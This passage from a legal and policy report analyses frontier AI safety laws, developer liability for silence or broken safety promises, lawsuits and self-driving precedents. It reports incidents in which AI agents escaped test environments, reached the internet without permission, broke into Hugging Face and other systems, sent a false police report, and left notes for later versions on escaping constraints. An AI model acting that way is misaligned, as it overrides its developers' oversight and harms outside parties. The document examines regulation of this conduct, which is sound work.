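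SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and large developers may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. A statement is exempt if it was both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. For example, when Anthropic graded its biological and chemical weapons risk in February 2026, it did not know that its filters were off on the contractor platforms. An honest mistake like this satisfies the good-faith condition, but lawyers could still argue about whether it was reasonable to rely on a safeguard without checking that it was running.

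This exemption makes it safer for developers to be candid than to reassure the public, though saying nothing is safest where the law doesn't require a document. A company that states how many tests it ran and what they cannot rule out will find it much easier to show that its statement was reasonable than one that declares its model safe.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally stricter than California's law. The version the legislature passed in 2025 prohibited developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March 2026 according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), does not include that prohibition. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that it also cut the maximum fines to a tenth of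 their original size. The maximum is now $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

What remains of New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) closely follows SB 53, with much of the same wording, but it shortens the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours. That period starts when the developer determines that an incident has happened or learns enough to reasonably believe it. The act also creates an office in the state's financial regulator that can make rules and consider additional reporting requirements. California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable general power, so New York may be able to respond to new dangers without passing another law.

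Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Its main addition is that, from 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor may read the unredacted documents, and the developer must publish the audit report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it.

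The audit tests only whether the developer complied with the section of the law on frameworks and published reports, including whether it followed its own framework. It does not test whether the framework is any good, and it does not cover the duty to report incidents, which is in another section. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) also predicts that there will be few qualified auditors at first, because financial auditors may know too little about AI safety and safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence.

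Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a de facto national standard because developers release the same models across the country. Developers will tend to follow the strictest version of each duty. For example, a company that has to report an incident to New York within 72 hours gains little by waiting another 12 days to tell California.

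### The European Union

The EU's AI Act differs from the American laws in what information regulators, businesses and the public receive. Since August 2025, Article 53 has required providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, including test results, and give it to the European Commission's AI Office on request. They must also give companies that build on their models enough information to understand what the models can and cannot do. None of the American laws includes this duty, which would help a business such as HubSpot that builds its agents on OpenAI's models. Providers must also publish a summary of the content used for training, but it reveals little about safety.

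Providers have further duties if their models pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Article 55 requires these providers to test and secure their models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents without undue delay.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how companies can meet the EU AI Act's requirements. Companies that sign its safety chapter send the AI Office their full safety framework and a detailed report on each model. They promise to make a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach within five days and on a death within ten. They publish summaries of the framework and model reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. A company that doesn't sign must still meet the Act's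 requirements in some other way.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| The public receives | Framework and a report on each model | Framework and a report on each model | The same, plus a redacted audit report | Training-content summary; safety summaries where necessary |
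| The regulator receives | Incident reports and summaries on internal use | The same, plus details of ownership and contacts | The same as New York | Full framework and model reports from signatories; incident reports |
| Incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Compulsory yearly audit | No | No | Yes | No |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

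European officials can therefore learn considerably more than Californian ones, but the public has a firmer right to a safety report in California. The fines differ most. A developer with $10 billion in annual revenue that spent $200 million on computing for a model could be fined up to $1 million for a first violation in California and up to $300 million in Europe. The vetoed SB 1047, which tied fines to computing cost, would have allowed a fine of up to $20 million.

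### Why the July 2026 break-ins did not count

OpenAI's models had broken into another company's servers, yet California's law did not oblige OpenAI to tell anyone. SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm
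- a developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk

Nobody has reported an injury from the Hugging Face break-in or damage close to $1 billion, so deception is the remaining criterion. OpenAI's models escaped their test environment through a software flaw, and it is debatable whether that deceived OpenAI. In a letter to the company, published by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), 15 state attorneys general cite press reports of an agent that left notes, apparently for later versions of itself, on how to escape OpenAI's internal constraints. Leaving such notes is closer to deception, but someone would still have to show that it increased the risk of a catastrophe as the law defines one.

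The duty to publish a transparency report did not help either, because it begins when a developer makes a model available to others, and OpenAI was testing one of these models before release. The newer laws in New York and Illinois would not have made a difference, because they copied California's four definitions, and a 72-hour deadline does not matter if the event does not count as an incident. The European code could have applied, since it covers serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model, but it is less clear how it treats an American test of an unreleased model. Any report would have gone to the AI Office, not the public.

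On 21 August, OpenAI became the first major developer to ask California to change SB 53. It wants the law to cover models during training and evaluation, and to require monitoring for potential serious incidents, according to *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI would define these incidents narrowly, as conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. It also wants stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development.

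OpenAI's proposal would cover the break-ins that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed, but it might still miss the warnings that came first. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents reaching the internet without permission. If the agents had not threatened any outsider's confidential information, the proposal would not have required OpenAI to report this, even though it was the best moment to intervene.

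The proposal's emphasis on extending SB 53 to training is also slightly odd, because the law's incident rules already apply whether or not a model is on sale. A model above the computing threshold can therefore cause a reportable incident while it is still inside the company. The July events fell outside those rules mainly because three of the four definitions of an incident require casualties or a catastrophe. Extending the law to training would achieve little unless California also relaxed that requirement, so OpenAI's new definition of an incident matters more than the extension.

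OpenAI had its own reasons to ask for the amendment. It had already faced the consequences of disclosing, and the amendment would make competitors disclose similar events. This self-interest does not count against the proposal, because a duty that applies to everyone removes the disadvantage of being the only company to report.

### Federal proposals

Congress was considering two approaches in September. One bill would require AI companies to report dangerous behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight, before it causes harm. Its sponsor called it a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill", Merken and Scarcella report. Because the bill's reporting requirement is based on behaviour rather than the number of casualties, it could cover the warning signs that the state laws miss.

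Senators were also discussing a duty of care, under which developers would have to show that they had taken reasonable steps to prevent their systems from causing harm. One proposal would let the secretary of commerce demand evidence of those steps. A duty of care would go further than any of the state laws, because a developer could follow its own framework and still breach the duty if the framework was unreasonable. Neither approach had become law by 16 September.

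A federal law might also weaken the state laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. All three states let developers meet some of their duties by following an equivalent federal standard that the state has approved. Illinois will accept only a federal standard that requires equally strict outside audits. The states have little to approve for now because the federal review of new models that President Trump ordered in June is voluntary, as Latham & Watkins notes.

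### Enforcement so far

The best-documented accusation under SB 53 is the Midas Project's complaint that OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards against deception and sabotage that its framework required. OpenAI's defence depends on its belief that the model lacks long-range autonomy.

OpenAI cannot measure that ability definitively, so it relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led public rankings for completing tasks autonomously, so the company could not rule out that the newer model had the ability. The dispute is partly about the model's safety status, which nobody had established, and partly about who bears the consequences of that doubt. SB 53 does not settle the dispute,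 because it holds OpenAI to whatever the company's own framework says.

A court would also have to decide what the framework meant. OpenAI called the wording ambiguous and explained its intention in the safety report released with the model. OpenAI could probably rely on that explanation if it only clarified the text, but if it changed the text, OpenAI may have had to publish a modified framework and a justification. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode thought the original wording was clear. The Midas Project said that a company that finds its own rules unclear should fix them before the release.

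Members of the public can complain, but only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. In February, his office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The most important part of SB 53 remains uncertain because companies cannot know how precisely they must follow their frameworks until a court rules on a case like this one.

The Hugging Face break-in brought a faster response. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued in mid-November, accusing OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not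 the Wild West*, 2026). OpenAI has yet to answer these allegations at trial.

AP's *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) describes a case about deceptive safety claims and danger to the public. Such a case does not depend on SB 53, which expressly leaves a developer's other legal duties in place. The 15 attorneys general who wrote to OpenAI in August relied on consumer-protection and data-privacy laws, and none of their states has a frontier AI law. They also demanded that OpenAI stop its most aggressive hacking tests until it could show they were under control, which SB 53 gives no one the power to order. So far, the strongest official action has come under general laws rather than the new disclosure rules.

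### Evidence for later rules, or a record of intentions?

The best argument for SB 53 is that legislators do not yet know what to require. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report published in November, argues that lawmakers who act too early may lock in rules that do not work, but if they wait for proof, the harm may come first. SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions, requires them to disclose the evidence behind those precautions and lets the government check. California can write better rules once it has seen what companies do.

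The report acknowledges that SB 53 should not be the last law on the subject. California still needs more people able to evaluate AI models, adequate reporting of serious incidents, and a plan for AI that automates its own research. Some contributors have since moved to organisations with a direct interest, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. Readers should know this, although it doesn't invalidate the argument.

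Critics reply that such a law records what companies intend without making anything safer. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, complained to Nolan about how little SB 53 requires: "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice". The text supports him, because a developer could comply in full by publishing a framework with a very high danger threshold and truthfully reporting that its model is below it. SB 53 states that collective safety will depend in part on developers "taking due care", but it does not require them to do so.

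Both sides can be right, because a law may produce useful evidence without reducing risk directly. The July break-ins are the obvious case for judging whether SB 53 collects the right evidence. They showed that models would attack real companies to pass a test, that developers could miss these attacks, and that the isolation around their tests was weak. Any future rule-maker would want to know this, but the public learned it from a victim, from journalists and from companies that had no duty under SB 53 to report it, so the law failed at the task its defenders consider most important.

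SB 53 also gives California limited means to check what developers report. State officials receive summaries that developers write themselves. The Office of Emergency Services has no power under the law to test a model or inspect a company, and the law has no equivalent of Illinois's auditor. An attorney general can demand documents, but usually only after something has gone wrong. California could fairly easily correct the law's faults by adding near misses to the definition of an incident and giving someone access to the evidence behind the summaries. Until then, the case for SB 53 as a source of evidence depends more on possible amendments than on what the law has produced.

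### Do enforceable promises become weaker ones?

A law that punishes developers for breaking their promises but accepts weak promises rewards vague language. Suppose that one developer promises to stop any training run within an hour of detecting unauthorised internet access, and another promises to "take appropriate action". If each lets such a run continue for three hours after detection, the first has broken its framework and can be fined. The second probably has not, although it behaved the same way and told the public less beforehand.

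Developers have weakened some promises. xAI replaced "would" with "may" throughout its framework in 2025, and Anthropic dropped its promise to pause less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect. The timing does not prove that the law caused these changes. xAI made its change before Newsom signed the bill, though the legislature was already considering it. Anthropic cited careless competitors as the reason for its decision, and Karnofsky had started arguing for the change in February 2025, seven months before SB 53 became law.

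In December 2025, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. This separation may let a company keep making bold promises without risking a fine for each one it breaks. But readers could easily assume that California enforces the voluntary policy, when the main legal check on it would be the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

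However, some evidence suggests that legal requirements lead developers to disclose more. The Future of Life Institute found that five developers published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. A list of ten compulsory topics also makes it harder to leave out an awkward one, such as internal use. With fines capped at $1 million per violation, a company has little financial reason to delete a promise that helps it recruit staff or win customers. It may worry more that plaintiffs will use a precise promise as evidence in a larger lawsuit.

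Making frameworks enforceable has probably made them broader and more cautiously worded, but nobody has yet compared developers' promises before and after SB 53 in a way that separates the law's effect from that of competition. Legislators could reduce the incentive to be vague by setting minimum commitments, such as a maximum time to halt a run that has escaped its limits. They could also require companies to announce a weaker promise 30 days before relying on it, whereas California now lets them announce it up to 30 days afterwards.

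## What legal liability follows from silence, disclosure and broken promises?

A developer's largest legal risks probably come from laws much older than SB 53. Companies that hide dangers already face product liability, consumer protection and securities claims, which can cost far more than $1 million per violation. This section covers American law. Many details vary by state, and courts have only begun to apply it to AI.

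Suppose a developer sells an agent that manages apartment buildings. It books repairs and controls the heating, doors and gas supply. The developer learns that in 2 of every 1,000 tasks the agent takes a harmful action that nobody approved, such as reopening a gas valve that a plumber had shut. A landlord who gives it 50 tasks a day can expect three of these actions a month.

In the first version, the developer stays silent about the rate. In the second, it publishes the rate. In the third, it had promised to suspend the agent if the rate rose above 1 in 1,000, but it keeps the agent running and tells nobody the rate. In all three, gas from a reopened valve explodes and injures the landlord and a neighbour who has never heard of the agent.

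### Failure to warn and defective design

The landlord can argue that the developer should have warned him about a danger it knew of. A developer that stayed silent has little defense, except perhaps that the landlord would have used the agent the same way even if warned. Many states require the developer to warn existing customers even if it discovered the rate only after the sale. Avoiding tests does not protect the developer either, because courts generally expect a manufacturer to know what an expert in its field would have found out.

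Publishing the rate gives the developer a defence if the warning is adequate. "Harmful unapproved actions: 0.2%" on page 140 of a system card is probably not an adequate warning. The landlord needs a prominent notice that the agent may reopen a closed gas valve and that he should shut off the supply by hand during repairs.

Even a perfect warning does not excuse a design that the developer could reasonably have made safer. Suppose a system takes a harmful action in 2 of every 1,000 tasks, and each one causes an average of $2,000 in losses, or $4 per task. If having a person approve gas and door commands would cost 50 cents per task and prevent three quarters of the harm, a developer that omits this step saves 50 cents per task and leaves others with $3 in losses. In most states that would be strong evidence of a defective design, even if the developer had published the rate of harmful actions.

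The neighbour never saw a warning and had no chance to refuse the agent. In 1969 California's Supreme Court ruled that bystanders can sue over defective products, reasoning that they need more protection than buyers because they cannot inspect the product or choose another. A warning to the landlord still matters to her because he might take precautions that protect them both. If he ignores it, the developer can argue that he shares the blame, which may reduce what it pays her but is unlikely to clear it of liability.

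Courts have not settled whether software counts as a product. If it is treated as a service, people who sue usually have to prove carelessness. Injury law also rarely compensates purely financial losses, so customers of the invoice agent would have to rely mainly on their contracts and consumer law.

Under a California law in force since January, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend itself by arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The company can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm, but that is hard to maintain if it has measured how often such harm happens.

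### Punitive damages

Punitive damages, which are meant to punish the company rather than compensate the victim, depend heavily on what the company knew. To win them in California, a plaintiff needs clear and convincing evidence of fraud, oppression or malice, and malice includes consciously disregarding other people's safety. Someone senior in the company must also have taken part in the conduct or approved it.

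In 1981 a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages against Ford over the fuel tank of its Pinto. Ford's managers had known from crash tests that the tank was dangerous and that the fixes were cheap. The US Supreme Court has since indicated that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, so a neighbour with $2 million of injuries might win up to about $18 million in punitive damages on top of compensation.

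The silent developer is in a similar position to Ford, because it knew about the danger and concealed it. Publishing the rate proves that the developer knew, but it is also evidence that the developer took other people's safety seriously, especially if it was working on a fix. The third developer faces the greatest legal risk, because it named the rate at which the agent should stop and then ran the agent at twice that rate.

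### Deceptive practices

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can act against a company whose statements or omissions are likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their decisions. It does not have to prove intent. Merken and Scarcella explain that the FTC could act against an AI company that conceals known security weaknesses or makes inaccurate claims about its safeguards. In September the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers.

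If the silent developer advertises that its agent "works safely while you sleep", it is misleading its customers. If it makes no claim about safety, deception is harder to prove, but failing to warn can still be an unfair practice. The FTC reached that conclusion in 1984 about International Harvester, which knew that its tractors could spray hot fuel at their drivers and had not warned them adequately. Such accidents were so rare that the commission did not consider the silence deceptive, but it found the silence unfair because the injuries were severe and a proper warning would have cost little.

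The developer that publishes the rate is fairly safe from a deception claim as long as its advertising does not contradict the figure. The third developer misleads customers as long as its promise stays on its website. The FTC has long treated broken privacy policies as deceptive. Facebook paid nothing when it settled charges that it had broken its privacy promises, because the FTC can usually fine a company only for violating an existing order or a specific rule. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the order from that settlement.

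States can often seek penalties for a first offence. Florida is asking for up to $10,000 per violation in its case against OpenAI, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). At that rate, if a company misled 5,000 landlords and a court counted each one as a violation, the maximum penalty would be $50 million.

### When is a published policy a promise?

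A customer can most easily enforce a safety policy that is part of the contract. Software companies tend to keep such policies out of the contract with a clause stating that the written terms are the whole agreement.

If the developer's promise was not part of a contract, the landlord could still argue that he reasonably relied on it and that letting the developer break it would be unjust. The promise would have to be clear, such as "We will suspend the agent above 1 in 1,000" rather than "we may take appropriate action". He would also have to show that he relied on it, for example by cancelling his own gas-monitoring service after reading it. The developer would answer that it had reserved the right to change its policy, which is a good defence if it did so before the agent exceeded the rate, but a poor one if the promise was still in place.

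The neighbour never heard the developer's promise, but she may still have a claim over its breach if the landlord relied on it. Courts sometimes hold a company responsible when it undertakes to protect people and somebody else drops a precaution as a result. If the landlord cancelled the gas monitoring because of the promise, the neighbour was worse protected than if the developer had said nothing.

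Government lawyers don't have to show that anybody relied on a developer's promise. They can sue over a misleading policy under consumer protection law or, if the developer is large enough and the policy concerns catastrophic risk, under SB 53's ban on false statements.

### What investors can claim

Investors can sue a company if a false or misleading statement about something important lost them money. They usually have to show that the company knew the statement was misleading or was reckless about it. But a company can be liable for even an honest mistake in the document it files to sell shares to the public.

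In the table, the developer knows about the rate of 2 in 1,000, and the agent is a large part of its business.

| What the developer tells investors | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the agent's errors | Usually no claim |
| "Safety is at the heart of everything we do" | Usually no claim, because the statement is too vague |
| "Our agent asks for approval before risky actions" | A strong claim, because this is a half-truth |
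| "Our agent could take actions that nobody approved" | A possible claim, because it already does |
| "Our agent takes harmful unapproved actions in 2 of 1,000 tasks" | No claim about the rate |
| "We suspend the agent above 1 in 1,000", while it is still running | A strong claim, because the statement is false |

The first row follows from a 2024 Supreme Court ruling that, under the main anti-fraud rule, silence is misleading only if it makes something else the company said misleading. Complete silence is therefore safer with investors than with injured customers. But a company that sells shares has to say a good deal about its business, and an omission can make even one confident sentence about safeguards misleading.

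Vague statements may not create liability. In 2017, a federal appeals court ruled that Hewlett-Packard's investors could not sue over its ethics code after its chief executive broke it, because such codes express aspirations. Under a 2015 Supreme Court decision, an opinion such as "we believe the agent is acceptably safe" can mislead investors if the company does not believe it or leaves out facts that undermine the basis for its belief.

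Google's parent company, Alphabet, paid $350 million to settle a lawsuit over the mistake in the fourth row. In 2018 Google found that a flaw in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data. According to the investors who sued, the company kept quiet after an internal memo warned that disclosure would attract regulators. Alphabet told investors that the risks it had listed, which included security flaws that might occur, had not materially changed. The settlement came after a federal appeals court let the case proceed in 2021. Other courts have been more lenient about warnings that a problem might occur.

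AI developers write many such warnings. Anthropic told investors in October that its models could develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, Ortutay reported. Warning that this "could" happen is sound unless the company already knows that it has.

Merken and Scarcella note that public companies must also disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is important to investors. An agent that broke into its own developer's systems could trigger this rule, but a wrongly opened gas valve probably would not.

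### Does candour create liability?

Lawyers often advise companies to say little, because anything they publish can become evidence. OpenAI's experience partly supports this. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit, sued the company in September over the Hugging Face break-in. According to Bot Mutiny, much of LASST's account comes from OpenAI's own technical report and from one that METR released the same day.

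But once the neighbour sues, she can obtain test results and internal messages that the developer kept from the public, and staff may have to testify. A jury would then learn both the rate and that the developer had concealed it.

Publishing the rate may still lead more people to sue, because they learn what injured them. Suppose the agent injures 100 people. If the developer stays silent, perhaps 10 of them trace the injury to the agent and sue, and each case costs $1 million because juries punish concealment. If it publishes, perhaps 30 people sue and each case costs $250,000. Silence then costs $10 million and publishing costs $7.5 million. Publishing would cost more only if more than 40 of the 100 sued. If the warning also led landlords to take precautions that halved the injuries, more than 40 of the 50 people still injured, or 80%, would have to sue.

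These numbers are invented, and a developer whose customers rarely discover what went wrong could reasonably expect silence to cost less. But anyone who claims that disclosure creates liability has to count the injuries and punishment it prevents, as well as the lawsuits it leads to.

The claim is most convincing for what a company publishes after an accident. If the developer fixes its agent, federal courts won't let the neighbour use the fix to prove that the old version was defective. Courts have generally not extended this protection to the investigation that led to the fix. A company that publishes a frank investigation therefore gives plaintiffs evidence, though they could probably have obtained most of it anyway.

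Hugging Face, which had the most obvious claim against OpenAI, had not sued by early October. In July it had thanked OpenAI for its openness. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, attributed Hugging Face's inaction to "structural reasons" that he did not specify.

### Cases that have ended

American courts have decided little about what AI developers say on safety, though the hub announced in Future of Life Institute's *Dangerously close* tracks more than 200 AI lawsuits, many of them recent and about chatbots. In November 2025, Faegre Drinker's *Potential Challenges to State AI Laws; Senate Hearing on AI* (2025) described a surge of claims under traditional theories of liability that chatbots had caused physical or psychological harm. In March, Axios (2026) suggested that judges' rulings could become de facto safety standards.

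The settlement most similar to the building agent's case involved Pieces Technologies, whose software summarises hospital patients' records. Pieces had advertised a severe error rate of less than 1 in 100,000. In September 2024 the attorney general of Texas alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty, but it agreed to explain how it calculates such figures and to tell customers about known harmful uses. A developer can therefore face legal trouble for publishing a figure that the evidence does not support.

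Two months later the FTC settled with Evolv, which sells AI-based security scanners to schools. The agency alleged that Evolv had exaggerated the scanners' ability to detect weapons and ignore harmless objects. Evolv agreed to stop making unsupported claims and to let some schools cancel their contracts.

The most important ruling on whether AI is a product came from a federal judge in Florida in May 2025. Megan Garcia had sued Character.AI and Google after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a chatbot, killed himself. The judge allowed her to treat the app as a product, at least where she blamed its design rather than the ideas in its output. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court ruled on the question.

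Elon Musk lost his lawsuit against OpenAI this year, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #73*. He had accused the company of abandoning the charitable purpose for which he gave it money. The case was about a founding mission, so it offers little guidance on whether anyone can enforce a precise safety threshold.

### Lawsuits over loss of control

Several larger cases are still pending, and their claims remain allegations.

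| Filed in 2026 | Who is suing whom | Main legal claims | What they want |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 June | Florida against OpenAI and Sam Altman | Deceptive practices, negligence, strict liability, misrepresentation, public nuisance | Penalties, damages, repayment of profits, court orders |
| 29 September | LASST against OpenAI | Unfair competition, based on California's computer crime law | An order against unauthorised access |
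| 12 November | Four non-profits against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX | Unfair competition | Court orders |
| 16 November | California against OpenAI | Unfair competition, public nuisance | Penalties and court orders |

Florida's case is closest to the silent version of the building agent. The state claims that OpenAI aggressively marketed ChatGPT while concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings, according to Fischer, in *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*. The Florida Attorney General also wants to hold Altman personally liable for what the complaint calls "reckless and willful conduct". If that succeeded, executives would have more reason to read their companies' safety reports. On 28 September, Florida asked for a temporary order to stop OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight.

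LASST alleges that OpenAI "knowingly" accessed Hugging Face's computers, or caused its agents to access them, without permission. California's ban on blaming the AI removes one defence, but LASST still has to prove that OpenAI knew. LASST alleges that the company was aware of hundreds of agents running out of control (Law360, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*). OpenAI could have known that agents had escaped a test without knowing that they would break into a particular company, and the case may depend on that difference. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

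Private plaintiffs under California's unfair competition law must also have lost money or property themselves. LASST argues that it meets this requirement because its staff spent dozens of hours briefing officials and the public instead of doing other work. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a medical association in 2023, but LASST will have to show that it did this work for reasons other than preparing to sue.

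In November AI companies began to face what Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, call "loss-of-control lawsuits". The non-profits' case, set out in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), is the broadest because the plaintiffs describe the danger as an industry-wide problem. The plaintiffs, who include the consumer group Public Citizen, allege that AI agents tried to hack a university's digital library, got into an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. They accuse the developers of knowingly building technology that poses catastrophic risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*.

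California's own case relies more on what OpenAI told the public. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI promised strict control and constant oversight of its experiments while failing to follow its own internal policies. This resembles the third version of the building agent, though a court would have to decide whether OpenAI's assurances were as definite as "1 in 1,000".

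The state also alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give investigators details of every incident. According to the state, OpenAI claims it learned from Hugging Face that it had lost control, days after the attack. In July, OpenAI had written that its own security team discovered the activity. The two accounts may be compatible, since a report from Hugging Face could have led the security team to look for the activity. If they are not, OpenAI's first disclosure could become evidence of deception, so developers have good reason to label early accounts as incomplete.

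In a public nuisance claim, the state has to show an unreasonable interference with something the whole public shares, in this case the safety of computers connected to the internet. It does not have to show that anyone read or believed a safety statement. California cities and counties used the same theory against companies that had promoted lead paint while knowing its dangers, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019. For bystanders such as the neighbour, a nuisance claim may be more useful than any law about disclosure.

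OpenAI responded that California had singled it out for problems that other major developers share, and that it had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to address them (Farrell, 2026, *Open AI hit with lawsuit in California over Hugging Face rogue agent*). Pointing to other companies with the same problems is a weak defence in court, but it raises the question of whether prosecutors pursue the companies they know most about. OpenAI's disclosures gave California a good deal of information, though Hugging Face had already made the break-in public.

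### Agreeing to slow down

A developer that decides on its own to suspend its agent has no antitrust problem. If it agrees with its rivals that they will all suspend their agents at rates above 1 in 1,000, customers could argue that the companies have stopped competing.

Four subscribers made this kind of argument on 18 September, when they sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok. Six days earlier, Anthropic's Dario Amodei had published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together, and leaders of the other three companies had publicly agreed the same day. The subscribers allege that this was an illegal agreement and would make their subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They do not object to a company slowing down by itself or asking the government for regulation.

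The plaintiffs have to prove an actual agreement, and public support for an idea may not be enough. They also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several developers described the competitive pressure "not to unilaterally slow". But that statement asked for government support, and the law strongly protects the right to lobby.

If the subscribers proved an agreement, safety might be a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had barred its members from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Court said that a group cannot justify restricting competition by claiming that competition itself is harmful.

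The most promising kind of safety commitment, a promise to delay deployment only if competitors also delay, can work where an unconditional promise fails. But it also looks more like an offer for competitors to accept, which raises the antitrust risk. Companies could reduce that risk by agreeing on how to measure an agent's error rate and deciding separately how to respond to the results.

Amodei asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that companies did not need to wait for one. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would exempt such powerful companies, because they could use the exemption to collude. The developers signed a White House accord 11 days after the lawsuit, but informal approval from officials does not make an illegal agreement legal.

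### Protecting companies that report

If fear of liability keeps companies silent, lawmakers could reduce liability for those that disclose. The RISE Act, a bill Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, would protect AI developers from some lawsuits when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use their products to serve clients. To qualify, a developer would have to publish a model card and the specification that guides the model's behaviour, and update the documentation as it discovered new failures. It would lose the protection if it had been reckless.

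Under such a law, a developer that sold to professionals would have a strong reason to publish the rate of 2 in 1,000 promptly. But it might then have little legal reason to reduce the rate, because the client's claim would be mainly against the professional. The main objection to safe harbours is that a company could be excused for its negligence by describing it accurately.

Aviation has a narrower model. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to report mistakes and near misses to NASA, which removes their names and passes on the lessons. If a pilot reports an accidental violation within ten days, the aviation regulator normally imposes no fine or suspension. The protection does not cover crimes, deliberate violations or accidents, and a pilot who has broken the rules in the previous five years cannot use it. It also does not stop an injured passenger from suing.

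An AI version of aviation's incident reporting system could collect the near misses that SB 53 leaves out. The developer of the building agent would report its error rate before anyone was hurt, and other developers could check their own agents for the same fault. Anonymity would be harder to preserve than in aviation because there are so few frontier developers. Companies also gain more than pilots do from a dangerous practice, so they have more reason to report it and then continue it.

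A confidential report would not warn the landlord either. Lawmakers could deal with this by protecting the report while leaving the underlying facts open to courts and customers. Since 2005, hospitals have similarly been able to keep the safety analyses they send to specialist organisations out of most lawsuits, but not the patients' original records. For the building agent, the developer's frank discussion of why the valves reopened would stay confidential, while the test results would not. The protection from fines could also expire after, say, 30 days unless the developer had brought the rate below a set limit or switched off the agent's control of the gas.

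## What has each approach cost self-driving vehicle companies?

Driverless taxis have carried paying passengers in American cities since 2020, so they have a longer public record than AI agents. In that time, Cruise concealed part of a crash, Tesla exaggerated what its cars could do, Waymo published its crash data, and Aurora promised not to launch until it had finished its safety case. The four companies' vehicles also differed in how well they drove, so the companies' results are only rough evidence of whether honesty helps or hurts a company.

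### Cruise

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who fell into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked hard, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour, according to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023). Cruise later said the car had mistaken the collision for a side impact, so it pulled over instead of making an emergency stop.

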